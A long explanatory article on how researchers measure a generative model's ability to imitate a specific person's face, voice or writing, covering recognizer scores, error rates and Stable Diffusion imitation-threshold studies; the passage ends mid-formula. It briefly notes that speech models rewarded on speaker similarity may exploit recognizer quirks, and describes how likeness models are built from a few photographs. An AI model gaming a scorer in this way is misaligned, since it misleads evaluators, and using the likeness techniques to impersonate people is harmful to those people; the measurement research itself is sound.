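# Measuring how well a trained model can imitate a specific person

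## What it means for a model to imitate a person, and how resemblance is scored

Generative models learn to produce images, text or speech by training on very large collections of such material. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its output. Many models can produce a picture of a particular person's face, a paragraph in their style or a sentence in their voice. Researchers measure how closely the output resembles the real person, and how much the resemblance depends on having that person's data in the training set. These measurements matter for voice-cloning fraud, for artists' and authors' complaints against AI companies, and for people who want a company to remove them from its model.

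### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Ilse Varga, an invented example, presents a regional radio programme and writes a weekly newspaper column. Someone who asks whether a model "has" her may mean one of four things. Membership means the training set contains some of her data, such as a photograph or an hour of broadcasts. Memorization means the model can reproduce a specific item, such as the opening of one of her columns, exactly or almost exactly. Attribute extraction means a user can get facts about her from the model, such as her home town. Imitation means the model can produce new work that people would recognize as hers, such as a sentence she never said, spoken in her voice, or a portrait of her that nobody took.

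Having a person's picture in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model can imitate them. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training images are public. For people with only a few pictures in the training data, the generated faces scored close to zero for resemblance. The model could therefore be unable to draw Varga even if her photograph is among the 2.3 billion captioned images it was trained on.

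A model can also imitate a person who was not in its training data. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of StyleTTS2, a speech model that takes a short recording of a speaker and reads new text in that voice. The tests scored the output's resemblance to recordings of the real speakers on a scale where 1 is the maximum. In one set of tests, speakers from the training data averaged 0.87 to 0.88, and speakers from outside it averaged 0.89 to 0.90. A model could therefore imitate Varga's voice from a clip of her programme even if she was not in its training data.

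Attribute extraction does not require her writing to be in the training data either. The model may have trained on a profile that a colleague wrote, or a user may paste in one of her columns and ask where the writer probably grew up. A model may also reproduce a widely reprinted column word for word but fail to write a new one in her manner. Storing a text is the only one of the four properties that always implies another, membership, because a model cannot have stored a text that was not in its training set.

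Verma and colleagues distinguish memorization from imitation similarly. They define memorization as the replication of one training image, while imitation requires that the person be recognizable across different prompts. Their general definition, however, is based on similarity to the training images, so it applies only to people who appear in the training data. That suits an image generator that works from a name, but it would exclude a speech model that clones the voice of someone it wasn't trained on.

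### Three routes to an imitation

A user can get a model to imitate Varga in three ways, each of which uses a different source of information about her.

The user can prompt the model with the person's name. Verma and colleagues used five short prompts, including "A photorealistic close-up photograph of" followed by the name, and generated 200 images from each. The name is the only information about the face in the prompt, so any likeness must come from the weights. Of the three routes, this one reveals the most about what the model retained from training on ordinary web data.

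The user can instead give the model a reference sample (a recording, photograph or text) along with the request. StyleTTS2 works this way. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) also used reference samples, giving six chatbots three product reviews by one person and asking them to write a fourth. Much of the likeness then comes from the sample, so a good result is weak evidence about the training set.

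The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on material from one person. A handful of items may be enough to try this. *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026), a study of defences against unwanted portraits, fine-tuned image generators on four photographs per person. Fine-tuning stores information about the person in the model's weights, but the user does this after the developer has finished training the model.

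The routes give different results even on the same underlying model. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) compared several of them on about 300 people. Given one clear reference photograph, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 produced new pictures with an average face similarity of 0.64. Adding a profile that the researchers' system had trained once on photographs of the person raised the average to 0.78. For a second model, NB2, the profile raised it from 0.50 to 0.75. The researchers work for the company that sells the profile system, so its lead over competitors deserves some caution. Still, NB2's score of 0.50 applies to its use with one photograph and is not a limit on what the model can do.

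Routes can also mix unintentionally. If a user supplies a film star's name and photograph, the weights and the photograph both contribute, and the score cannot show how much each contributed. A finding that a model can or cannot imitate someone is therefore ambiguous unless the route is stated.

### From two photographs to a verdict

Scoring relies on a second system, a recognition model, which developers built to decide whether two photographs, recordings or texts come from the same person. It turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that items from one person lie close together. The face recognizer in *Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (2025) uses 512 numbers per face. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b* when one treats them as arrows:

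cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths makes only their directions count. Suppose two embeddings had just two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3). The products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the products cancel and the similarity is 0. Some studies report cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity, so smaller numbers mean closer embeddings.

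A similarity of 0.57 between a generated picture and the real Varga means little until we know how pairs of real items score. The next step is therefore to collect pairs of real items from the same person and pairs from different people. Gupta and Ishihara took two reviews by each of 2,144 Amazon reviewers to make 2,144 same-author pairs, and added an equal number of different-author pairs. They drew the pairs ten times. With their best recognizer, the average distance was 0.197 for same-author pairs and 0.371 for different-author pairs, and the two sets of distances overlapped somewhat.

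The researcher then picks a decision threshold, the score at which a pair counts as the same person. When the scores for same-person and different-person pairs overlap, any threshold produces two kinds of error, which *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) defines in the standard way. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that reach the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that fall below it. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal, and researchers often use it to summarize how good the recognizer is.

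There is no single correct way to choose a threshold. Gupta and Ishihara used the distance that best separated their two sets, 0.2648. Verma and colleagues had an easier choice because their same-person and different-person scores did not overlap. Among their hand-checked celebrity photographs, the lowest same-person similarity was 0.56 and the highest different-person similarity was 0.36, so they used the midpoint, 0.46, and made no errors on that set. A bank that uses voices as passwords would choose a threshold based on the false match rate it could tolerate.

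AUC measures the separation without setting a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Gupta and Ishihara tested six writing-style recognizers on their review data and got AUCs from 0.876 to 0.961.

The following scores are invented and far too few for a real study, but they show the whole calculation. A model given one reference photograph of Varga generates the pictures, and the scorer compares them with other real photographs of her.

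| What is compared (all scores invented) | Similarity scores |
|---|---|
| Two real photographs, same person | 0.82, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.47 |
| Two real photographs, different people | 0.61, 0.49, 0.35, 0.22, 0.10 |
| Generated picture and real Varga, model trained with her data | 0.71, 0.66, 0.62, 0.57, 0.55, 0.52, 0.46, 0.41, 0.38, 0.30 |
| Generated picture and real Varga, model trained without her data | 0.64, 0.56, 0.53, 0.51, 0.45, 0.42, 0.37, 0.33, 0.29, 0.24 |

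At a threshold of 0.50, one of the five different-person pairs passes (0.61) and one of the five same-person pairs fails (0.47), so both error rates are 20%, which is also the equal error rate. At 0.65, no different-person pair passes, but two same-person pairs fail. Comparing each of the five same-person scores with each of the five different-person scores gives 25 comparisons. The same-person score is higher in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88.

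### Capability, and the effect of training data

A model's per-person capability is the share of its outputs that pass the threshold for a given person and a given route. In the table, six of the ten pictures from the model trained with Varga's data reach 0.50, so its capability for her, by reference photograph, is 60%. Gupta and Ishihara use this kind of share as their success rate. Ren and colleagues call it the identity match rate, but they pool it over all their subjects and plot it for a range of thresholds. The range is useful because the methods differed little at lenient thresholds but diverged above about 0.6. The model's capability for Varga likewise falls from 60% to 20% if the threshold is raised to 0.65.

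Because the recognizer makes errors, the 60% pass rate should be read on a scale from roughly 20% to 80%. At a threshold of 0.50, the false match rate is about 20%, so a generator that ignored Varga and drew random strangers would still pass about that often. Real photographs of her would pass only about 80% of the time. Readers cannot place a pass rate on this scale unless the study also reports both error rates.

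The effect of training data is a difference in capability: the share of passing outputs from a model trained with the person's data, minus the share from a model trained without it, using the same route and threshold for both. The model trained without Varga's data passes 40% of the time, so the effect is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points. Most of her likeness in this example comes from the reference photograph. Prompting by name would probably give a different result. If the pass rates were 70% with her data and 20% without it, the effect would be 50 points, and the pass rate without her data would be at the floor.

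The model trained without the person also appears in the theory of unlearning, which is the attempt to make a finished model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. In *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, Sarwar, Dipta and colleagues (2026) write *A* for the training procedure, *D* for the full data and *D_f* for the part to forget. The original model is *A(D)*, and unlearning is judged against *A(D \ D_f)*, the model that the same procedure produces from the remaining data. They compare distributions of models because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data produce different models. For the same reason, one model of each kind is not really enough to establish an effect for Varga. Ten pictures from each are certainly too few, since a gap of six against four could easily arise by luck.

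Almost nobody runs this comparison at full scale. Verma and colleagues describe the ideal version for a face, which is to build training sets containing one, two, three or more pictures of a person, train a new model on each, and find the number at which the likeness appears. Even with an efficient search over the numbers, they estimate this would cost about $10 million for a person with 100,000 available pictures. They instead compared different people within a single trained model, which is much cheaper but requires assuming that people with many pictures and people with few are otherwise alike.

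### Where similarity scores mislead

Scores from different recognizers are not on a common scale. The six style recognizers that Gupta and Ishihara tried worked best with cosine-distance thresholds ranging from 0.12 to 0.40 on the same reviews. A text at distance 0.30 from an author's real work would pass as hers under two of these thresholds and fail under the other four. Voice scores also vary by recognizer. Two studies that used different ones reported similarity scores near 0.17 and near 0.63 for unrelated voices, so a reader who compared the scores directly could mistake the higher one for evidence of successful cloning.

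Scores from different recognizers can be compared by first translating them into error rates. *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026) does this by giving every recognizer the same images and setting each one's threshold separately, so that all have the same target false match rate. A pass then means roughly the same thing whichever recognizer produced it, at least on images like those used for the calibration.

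Similarity scores can partly reflect things unrelated to the person, such as clip length and background noise. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, split recordings of single speakers into two groups and measured how well seven voice recognizers could tell the groups apart. Since the speaker was the same, an ideal recognizer would do no better than chance, an equal error rate of 50%. Random splits gave about that rate. When the researchers put short clips in one group and long clips in the other, the error rate dropped to between 30% and 39%, so the recognizers were partly separating clips by length. Adding moderate noise lowered the rate to between 15% and 38%. Noise as loud as the speech lowered it to 10% or less, which means that the recognizers treated a noisy recording and its clean original as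 two different people. A simple change in the balance of high and low frequencies had the same effect on one older recognizer.

These effects can raise or lower a score. A clean clone made from Varga's crackling phone interview could score badly against the interview because of the crackle. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend generating the same sentences that the real recordings contain, checking noise levels in both the real and generated speech, and matching their frequency balance. Matching the frequency balance brought the error rates back to between 44% and 50%.

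They also found that the embeddings carried a good deal of information about pitch and timbre but little about speaking rate or how much the pitch varies, and no clean-up fixes this. A synthetic version of Varga's voice with the right timbre and somebody else's rhythm could therefore score very well, although her regular listeners might notice the difference at once.

Recognizers can also be less accurate for some groups of people. Verma and colleagues first used a recognizer called Facenet and got drastically different imitation scores for different demographic groups, because it had trouble telling apart individuals within some of them. They then tested eight recognizers on sixty celebrities in six groups defined by skin tone and perceived gender, and switched to one with low and fairly even error rates. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*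 (2025), an experiment with artificially degraded synthetic faces, found that false matches tended to be more common for Black people, especially Black women, and were often rarest for white men. Missed matches were generally more common for Asian and Black women.

This shifts both the floor and the ceiling for imitation scores. If the recognizer confuses women of Varga's background with one another, it will accept a generator's picture of another woman of that background as Varga, and the generator's measured ability to imitate her will be too high. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes the standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 as recommending one threshold for everybody, with error rates reported separately for each group. Separate reporting shows the differences in error rates but does not correct them.

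A model's average score doesn't show how close its best imitations are, and those matter most to a victim because a fraudster can generate a hundred clips and use the best one. If each clip independently had a 3% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of a hundred passes would be 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. Lertpetchpun and colleagues met a related problem when they tried to make StyleTTS2 unable to reproduce a list of fifteen speakers. For each generated clip, they measured the similarity to the other fourteen people on the list. With one method, the average was 0.70, well under their recognizer's default threshold of 0.86, but the similarity to the closest of the fourteen averaged 0.91.

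The highest of many scores can be high partly by chance. The unmodified StyleTTS2 also scored 0.91 in that test, so at least part of the closeness probably comes from searching fourteen voices for the nearest one. With a false match rate of 1%, a hundred independent comparisons with strangers have about a 63% chance of producing at least one false match. A threshold that suits a single comparison is therefore too lenient for the best of many, and a study that reports its best imitation should also report the best score from an equal number of strangers' recordings.

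A model can also score highly by copying. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) describes image systems that reproduce large parts of the reference photograph and get almost perfect identity scores for it. Pictures are commonly scored against the reference photograph that the model received, and *AnyPhoto* (2026) points out that pasting in that photograph unchanged would get the maximum score. It scores against a different real picture that shows what the prompt asks for, and separately reports how far the output leans towards the reference. A shared pose or direction of gaze also inflates the similarity, according to *Meta-LoRA* (2025), which leaves out the reference image and averages over other photographs of the same person. In text, a chatbot that lifts whole sentences from an author's reviews can pass for one that has learned her style. Holding back some real items for scoring helps with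 faces but much less with prose, because a lifted sentence still sounds like its author, so evaluators have to search the output for overlap with the sample.

The last difficulty is that developers increasingly train generators to score well on recognizers. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) and the *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describe speech models whose training reward includes the similarity between the speaker embeddings of the generated and the reference speech. A model can raise that reward by sounding more like the person or by exploiting quirks of the recognizer. If the same recognizer then judges the finished model, the score does not show which of these the model learned to do.

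Face-swapping software puts a target person's face into a picture of someone else. In *MYSTIQUE*, Cheng, Hyde and colleagues (2026) tested InSwapper, a widely used program that builds its output from a recognizer's embedding of the target. Its output scored 0.715 for similarity to held-back photographs of the target, while a real photograph of the target scored 0.677. The new system in *MYSTIQUE* scored only 0.601, yet human raters preferred it to InSwapper in 98% of trials. Cheng and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to face shape, because recognizers respond little to it and InSwapper mostly keeps the jawline of the person being replaced. The researchers designed the study and were comparing their own system with its rivals, so the raters' preference may be biased. But rater bias could not explain why a synthetic face scored higher than the target's own photograph, and a score above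 the level of real items is a sign that the measure has stopped working.

The easiest safeguard is to check results with a second recognizer that was not used in training. *S2SCORE* (2026) trained the speaker component of its automatic speech-translation scorer to follow one voice recognizer, then checked it against a held-out recognizer and human ratings.

### What human judges add

Human judgment is the obvious check on automatic scores, because imitating a person means being recognizable as that person, and legal tests of resemblance do not depend on cosine similarity. Researchers usually ask people to rate likeness on a short scale, then compute Spearman's rank correlation between the ratings and the automatic scores, which is 1 when both put all items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Verma and colleagues asked fifteen participants to rate generated pictures of forty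 celebrities from 1 to 5 and got a correlation of 0.85. For *S2SCORE*, the correlation with listeners' ratings of speaker similarity averages 0.86.

Figures like these depend heavily on which items the raters see. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, used 27,697 pairs of recordings that thirteen listeners had rated for similarity. They tried a dummy scorer that gives 1 to every same-speaker pair and 0 to every other pair. Although this scorer ignores degrees of similarity, its scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the listeners' ratings. The researchers therefore kept only the 16,905 pairs of different speakers and tested whether recognizers agree with listeners about which speakers sound alike.

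Voice recognizers' scores mostly did not agree very well with listeners' judgments. Across 35 ways of training a recognizer, the correlation with listeners ranged from 0.08 to 0.50 and had no detectable connection with the recognizer's equal error rate (+0.07). Two versions of one recognizer had the same error rate, 1.47%, but their correlations with listeners were 0.11 and 0.41. The difference came from the training objective. Versions that learned to sort recordings into a fixed list of speakers did worst, and versions that learned to place a recording near the average of the speaker's other recordings did best. Limiting one recognizer to three numbers per voice raised its correlation with listeners from 0.08 to 0.74 but made it poor at telling speakers apart.

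This fits the purpose of recognizers, which developers train to answer a yes-or-no question about identity. *PerFace* (2025) argues that face recognizers measure degrees of difference between people poorly for the same reason. The 0.85 may partly reflect the choice of celebrities. Half of the forty had more training pictures than the number at which Verma and colleagues place the start of imitation, and half had fewer, so the sample mixed good likenesses with near-total failures. A score can rank such a mixture well and still be unreliable in borderline cases, such as when a generated voice is somewhat like Varga's and we need to know whether her audience would take it for her. Verma and colleagues also checked their cut-off by counting ratings of 3 or more as a "yes", and found 82.5% agreement with it.

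Human judgments of resemblance also have faults. In the *MYSTIQUE* study, agreement between raters, corrected for chance agreement, was 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In 87% of trials, raters picked the same picture as both more lifelike and more like the target, so they may have been judging likeness by the quality of the picture.

How well the judges know the person also matters. Carbonneau and colleagues note that listeners who do not know a speaker have difficulty judging traits such as rhythm and pronunciation habits, which the embeddings also miss. Ren and colleagues addressed this by letting only the ten people depicted, and others who knew them personally, judge the pictures, in about a thousand blind comparisons. But they asked for an overall preference that combined likeness with image quality and how well the picture matched the prompt, so the result does not isolate likeness.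 A test of Varga's voice would avoid most of these problems if it mixed in real recordings of her and of similar-sounding presenters, and asked her regular listeners only who is speaking.

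## Faces: how many training images it takes

The best evidence on how imitation depends on exposure comes from faces. The makers of Stable Diffusion trained it on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, so outsiders could look up how often a person appeared in it. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) used these counts to estimate the imitation threshold, the number of training images at which a model starts to draw a person recognizably from the name alone. The published figures differ from those in the 2024 preprint. Both versions cover models from 2022, so their figures apply to an older generation of image generators.

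### The ideal experiment

In the ideal experiment described earlier, researchers train a series of models on data that differ only in the number of images of one person. The threshold is the exposure of the first model that can draw her:

threshold = min { *k* : *I*(*M_k*(*p*)) = 1 }

*M_k* is the model trained with *k* images of the person, *p* is a prompt containing her name, and *I* is 1 if the resulting picture is recognizable and 0 if it isn't.

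If extra images never make a likeness worse, a binary search can find how many are needed without training every model in the series. Each step trains a model in the middle of the remaining range, checks whether it succeeds and discards half the range. With 100,000 available images, this takes about 17 models, and the result would apply only to the person tested. One training run of Stable Diffusion cost around $600,000, which explains the earlier estimate of $10 million.

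### Comparing many people in one model

Verma and colleagues compared many people with different numbers of training images, instead of varying the number of images of one person. They picked 400 celebrities and 400 politicians. The celebrities ranged from people with no images in the training data to Donald Trump, with about 362,000. They used the model's results for a celebrity with, for example, 300 images to estimate how it would have done with 300 images of any other celebrity.

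To count each person's training images, the researchers searched the captions for each name, because running a face recognizer over billions of pictures would have cost too much. Only about 60% of the images whose captions named a person showed them, so the researchers also collected up to ten photographs of each person from a search engine and checked them by hand. For Miguel Bezos, for example, the automatic search had selected only pictures of Jeff Bezos. They kept a training image if a face in it reached a similarity of 0.46 with any of these photographs. For names with more than 100,000 captions, they checked 100,000 images and applied the proportion that matched to the rest.

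The counts are probably too low, because about a quarter of the image links no longer worked and for most people the researchers seem to have counted only the images they could still download. Someone with a count of 399 images may have had as many as 540 at the time of training.

Verma and colleagues also missed images that show a person without naming them in the caption. To measure this, they ran the recognizer over 100,000 random training images and looked for the ten most popular celebrities in their sample. The largest gap was for Abraham Lincoln, with 52 matching faces and only one caption that named him. They consider the resulting miss rate, 0.051%, low, but it is a share of all 100,000 images. At that rate, the full training set of 2.3 billion images would contain about 1.2 million pictures of Lincoln that don't name him, compared with the roughly 71,000 pictures they counted. The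 recognizer may have mistaken some other men for Lincoln, but then its filtering of the training images is less reliable than it looked. We also learn almost nothing from this check about people near the threshold, because someone with 400 such images would turn up in only about one in sixty random samples of that size.

A better defence of the method is that a picture without the person's name probably does little to teach a model which face goes with that name.

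The researchers then had the model draw each person 1,000 times, using prompts worded differently from the training captions so that it would be less likely to reproduce a training image. They compared the generated faces with only the ten training images that resembled them most on average, because using every training image could have lowered the score of an obvious likeness. For example, Samuel L. Jackson's training photographs vary a great deal in age, hair and beard, but the model always drew him as a bald, middle-aged man with little or no beard.

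This choice can raise scores for people with more photographs even if the drawings are no better, because the ten closest matches among 50,000 photographs will usually be closer than the ten closest among 50. The effect can't be very large, since people with a hundred or so images still scored close to zero.

Finally, the researchers sorted the people by exposure and ran a change-point algorithm on their scores. The algorithm divides the scores into stretches, gives each stretch its own average, and adds a break only if the fit improves enough to justify it. The imitation threshold is the exposure at the first break.

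### The thresholds

The 2024 version ran the algorithm once on each full set of people. The published version ran it on 1,000 random subsets and averaged the results.

| Model | Captioned images in training set | Celebrities (2024) | Celebrities (2025) | Politicians (2024) | Politicians (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model, a forerunner of Stable Diffusion | 400 million | not tested | 626 | not tested | 449 |
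| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 364 | 399 | 234 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 364 | 371 | 234 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 527 | 617 | 369 | 385 |

The identical 2024 figures for versions 1.1 and 1.5 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two models share a training set, the researchers tested both on the same people, and a break can fall only at the exposure of someone in the sample.

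Verma and colleagues give two margins of error for the celebrity threshold in version 1.1, ±3 and ±85. The smaller one appears to be the standard error of the average over 1,000 repetitions, because 85 divided by the square root of 1,000 is about 2.7. It would shrink with more repetitions. The larger one describes how much the threshold varies with the sample of people, so it is the one to use. With that margin, the threshold is roughly 300 to 500.

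Thresholds are highest for the smallest training set and next highest for the largest, so size doesn't explain the differences between models in any simple way. The researchers suspect that version 2.1 differs because of its text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers. They point out that versions 1.1 to 1.5, which all use the same encoder, have similar politician thresholds, between 234 and 252. But these versions also share their training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the encoder from that of the data.

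The researchers also applied the method to painting styles. Their 2024 figures ranged from 112 to 241 images, and three distinct values (112, 185 and 198) fell below the range of 200 to 600 in the abstract. The published figures range from 208 to 416. The estimate for classical artists in Stable Diffusion 1.1 rose from 112 in 2024 to 304 in the published version, for the same model, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers look for the break.

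In the human check described earlier, the raters' verdicts matched the threshold's predictions for about 33 of the forty celebrities. This supports a threshold near this value but can't confirm the exact number, because only about one in ten of the 400 celebrities had between 300 and 600 images. Moving the threshold anywhere within that range would change the prediction for only about four of the forty.

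### Three assumptions

Comparing different people is a fair substitute for the ideal experiment only under three assumptions, and Verma and colleagues tested each of them.

They first assume that people in the same group are interchangeable, meaning that the model would imitate them equally well after equal exposure. To test this, they averaged the differences in score across all pairs of people whose image counts differed by less than ten. The average was 0.0007 for celebrities and 0.0023 for politicians. Because they averaged signed differences, large differences in opposite directions cancel out. Many of the pairs are also uninformative. About fifty of the celebrities had fewer than ten images each, which gives more than 1,200 pairs of people whom the model could hardly draw.

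Another assumption is that nothing else affects both exposure and the score. Famous people have more pictures than obscure ones, but those pictures may also be better and more clearly captioned. The text encoder may also affect the score. Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 use one from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained earlier on its own collection of captioned images, and nobody counted how often each person appeared in that collection.

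To deal with this, the researchers set the exposure themselves. They chose ten people, mostly politicians, who had become well known only after Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data was collected. For each person, they fine-tuned the model on 50 to 800 photographs, mixed with enough random LAION images to make 10,000 in total. The model went through each mixture once. The average similarity score was 0.07 with 50 photographs, 0.16 with 100 and 0.21 with 200. It reached 0.26 with 250, 0.29 with 400 and 0.36 with 700, then fell to 0.34 with 800.

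The fine-tuning experiment is the strongest evidence in the study, because it shows that adding photographs of a person improves the likeness. The researchers go further and say that it confirms the threshold. Politicians above this model's threshold of 234 images scored 0.26 on average, and the fine-tuned model reached 0.26 at 250 photographs.

I find the match less convincing than it sounds, for two reasons. 

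The average of 0.26 covers every politician above the threshold, including those with many thousands of images, so it doesn't show how well the model draws someone with 234. The person's images also make up a far larger share of the fine-tuning mixture, where 250 photographs are one in every 40 images, than of the original training set, where 234 are about one in every ten million.

The remaining assumption is that every image of a person contributes equally. For each of five people, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 400 photographs drawn at random from a larger pool, and repeated this twenty times. The scores for each person hardly varied, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03. But this could happen even if some photographs were far more useful than others, because random batches of 400 contain a similar mix. The test is also evidence against treating images as interchangeable, since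 the five people's average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.38 with 400 photographs each, a gap well above the variation between batches.

The researchers attribute the lower thresholds for politicians to solo pictures, which also conflicts with the assumption that every image contributes equally. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many pictures of them alone. A solo picture makes it easier for the model to connect the name in the caption with the right face.

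### Whether there is a sharp threshold

In the fine-tuning results, the score rises fairly steadily and doesn't jump at 250 photographs. The largest increase is from 50 to 100. A change-point algorithm can find a break in a smooth slope as well as in a true step, so a break doesn't prove that imitation begins suddenly at that number of images. The 2024 version also reported second breaks at much higher counts, such as 8,571 images for celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which suggests that likeness keeps improving long after the first break.

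A score of 0.26 is also low for face recognition. With the same kind of recognizer, the researchers required a score of 0.46 to accept two real photographs as the same person. The average generated picture of a politician above the imitation threshold would fail this test, which they used to filter the training images. Some of the 1,000 pictures may be much better than average, and human raters may accept a looser likeness than a recognizer does. Still, the threshold marks the number of training images at which scores begin to rise noticeably, and the model may need far more before a typical picture passes as the person.

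### Why the threshold doesn't protect an individual

Some people's scores did not match their image counts. The actor Thandiwe Newton had only 172 images by the researchers' count but scored 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Many captions spelled her name Thandie Newton, and including those added 12,177 images, for a total of 12,349. The text encoder gives the two spellings nearly the same representation, with a similarity of 0.96, so images captioned with one spelling helped the model draw her when prompted with the other.

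Verma and colleagues found that aliases explained most of the people with low image counts and high scores. This is reassuring about the model's behaviour, but the researchers started looking for aliases because a score had surprised them, so other people in the sample may also be undercounted. Their list includes Lew Alcindor, the former name of the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with 508 images, and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, misspelled "Christiano", with 980.

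Cacee Cobb, an American television personality, had 706 images, well above the threshold, but the model drew her poorly. Only six of the images showed her alone. Sofia Hellqvist, now a Swedish princess, had 1,296 images and appeared alone in 67. Group pictures could explain about a fifth of the cases in which people had many images but low scores, and the researchers found no common cause for the others.

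Suppose that Ilse Varga, the invented radio presenter, has 300 captioned images in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.1. That is below the published threshold for celebrities (399) but above the one for politicians (284), and it isn't obvious which group a regional presenter belongs to. Even if it were, the group's threshold might not apply to her, because it is the point where the average score of a sorted group changes, and her own score depends on her solo pictures, her captions and the other names she goes by.

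The researchers acknowledge that their method can estimate a threshold for art styles in general but not for Van Gogh's in particular. Yet elsewhere they suggest that a model cannot reproduce a person who appears in fewer training images than this, and they offer the threshold as a basis for privacy and copyright claims. The evidence supports only a weaker conclusion, that a low count makes imitation by name unlikely, provided the count includes every name the person goes by. A low count doesn't rule imitation out, and a poor likeness doesn't show that the person's photographs were absent from the training data.

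### Newer generators

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for the image and video generators of 2025 and 2026. The method requires a searchable copy of the training captions and images, and the leading developers don't disclose theirs. An outsider can still ask a new model to draw 400 people by name and score the results, but can't rank those people by how many training images show them.

The thresholds for the old models are a poor guide to the new ones. Verma and colleagues say they cannot predict how the threshold would change with a larger model or dataset, and the thresholds for the four old models differed by several hundred images. Video would also need a new unit of exposure, because a ten-second clip contains hundreds of nearly identical frames. Counting each frame as an image would make a person who appeared in one clip seem as well represented as a minor celebrity.

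### Imitation from a few photographs

The threshold applies only when the model is given just a name. A user with photographs of the person can get around it, for example by fine-tuning the model on them. *No Way To Steal My Face* did this with four photographs. People who share fine-tuned models online can make one from as few as 20 photographs, in about 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Their targets include Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, many of whom probably have very few captioned images in any training set.

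These numbers are small even though 50 photographs produced a score of only 0.07 in the fine-tuning experiment above. The difference comes mainly from how the models were trained. Verma and colleagues wanted to mimic ordinary training, so they showed the model each photograph once, among thousands of unrelated pictures. Someone who wants a likeness of one person shows the model the same few photographs repeatedly. Exposure therefore depends on repetition and the amount of other material in the mixture, as well as the number of distinct images.

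Other generators need no training on the person at all. Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, a study of how to erase people from such a generator, describe how one called Arc2Face works. Like Stable Diffusion, it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step. At each step, a network predicts the noise as

*ε_θ*(*z_t*, *t*, *c*)

where *z_t* is the current noisy version of the picture in compressed form, *t* is the step, and *c* is the condition, the information about what the picture should show. In Stable Diffusion, *c* comes from the user's prompt. In Arc2Face, it comes from a face.

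A recognizer called ArcFace turns a photograph of the person into an embedding of 512 numbers. Arc2Face pads the embedding with zeros to 768 numbers, the length its text encoder uses for a word, and puts it in place of one word in the fixed sentence "photo of a … person". The text encoder's output for this sentence is *c*. The network has learned from other people's faces how to turn such embeddings into pictures, so it can draw someone whose exposure is zero.

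According to Cancino Estrada and colleagues, this approach keeps a person's identity more consistent than fine-tuning with text prompts, which often loses some of the likeness when the pose, lighting or expression changes. Scores for such a generator need care, because if ArcFace also does the scoring, it measures how well the picture reproduces the embedding the generator received. InSwapper, the face-swapping program that outscored a real photograph of its target, also works from an embedding.

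General-purpose image generators can now also work from a photograph. In tests by Ren and colleagues, average similarity ranged from 0.50 with one reference photograph to 0.78 with a stored profile of the person. When Stable Diffusion 1.1 was prompted by name, even the most heavily photographed celebrities reached only about 0.5. The studies scored their pictures differently, so the size of the gap means little, and nobody outside the companies knows how often Ren and colleagues' subjects appeared in the newer models' training data. But keeping every private person below 200 training images would not prevent this kind of imitation, because the user supplies the face.

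## Writing style: prompting compared with training on one author

Researchers who study written imitation rarely know how much of an author's work was in a model's original training data. They have mostly tested supplying that work afterwards, either by putting a few samples in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on the author's books. Prompted chatbots usually fail automatic tests of authorship, and the most successful one in a recent comparison relied heavily on copying. Fine-tuned models do far better, but the evidence for this comes from readers who compared their writing with that of human imitators, not with the author's own.

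### How software scores a writing style

Authorship verification means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. Forensic linguists use it on disputed messages. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. The linguists on the case saw that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she did.

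Software looks for such habits in bulk. One simple method, n-gram tracing, lists every run of nine characters in each text and measures how far the two lists overlap:

S(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / min(|*A*|, |*B*|)

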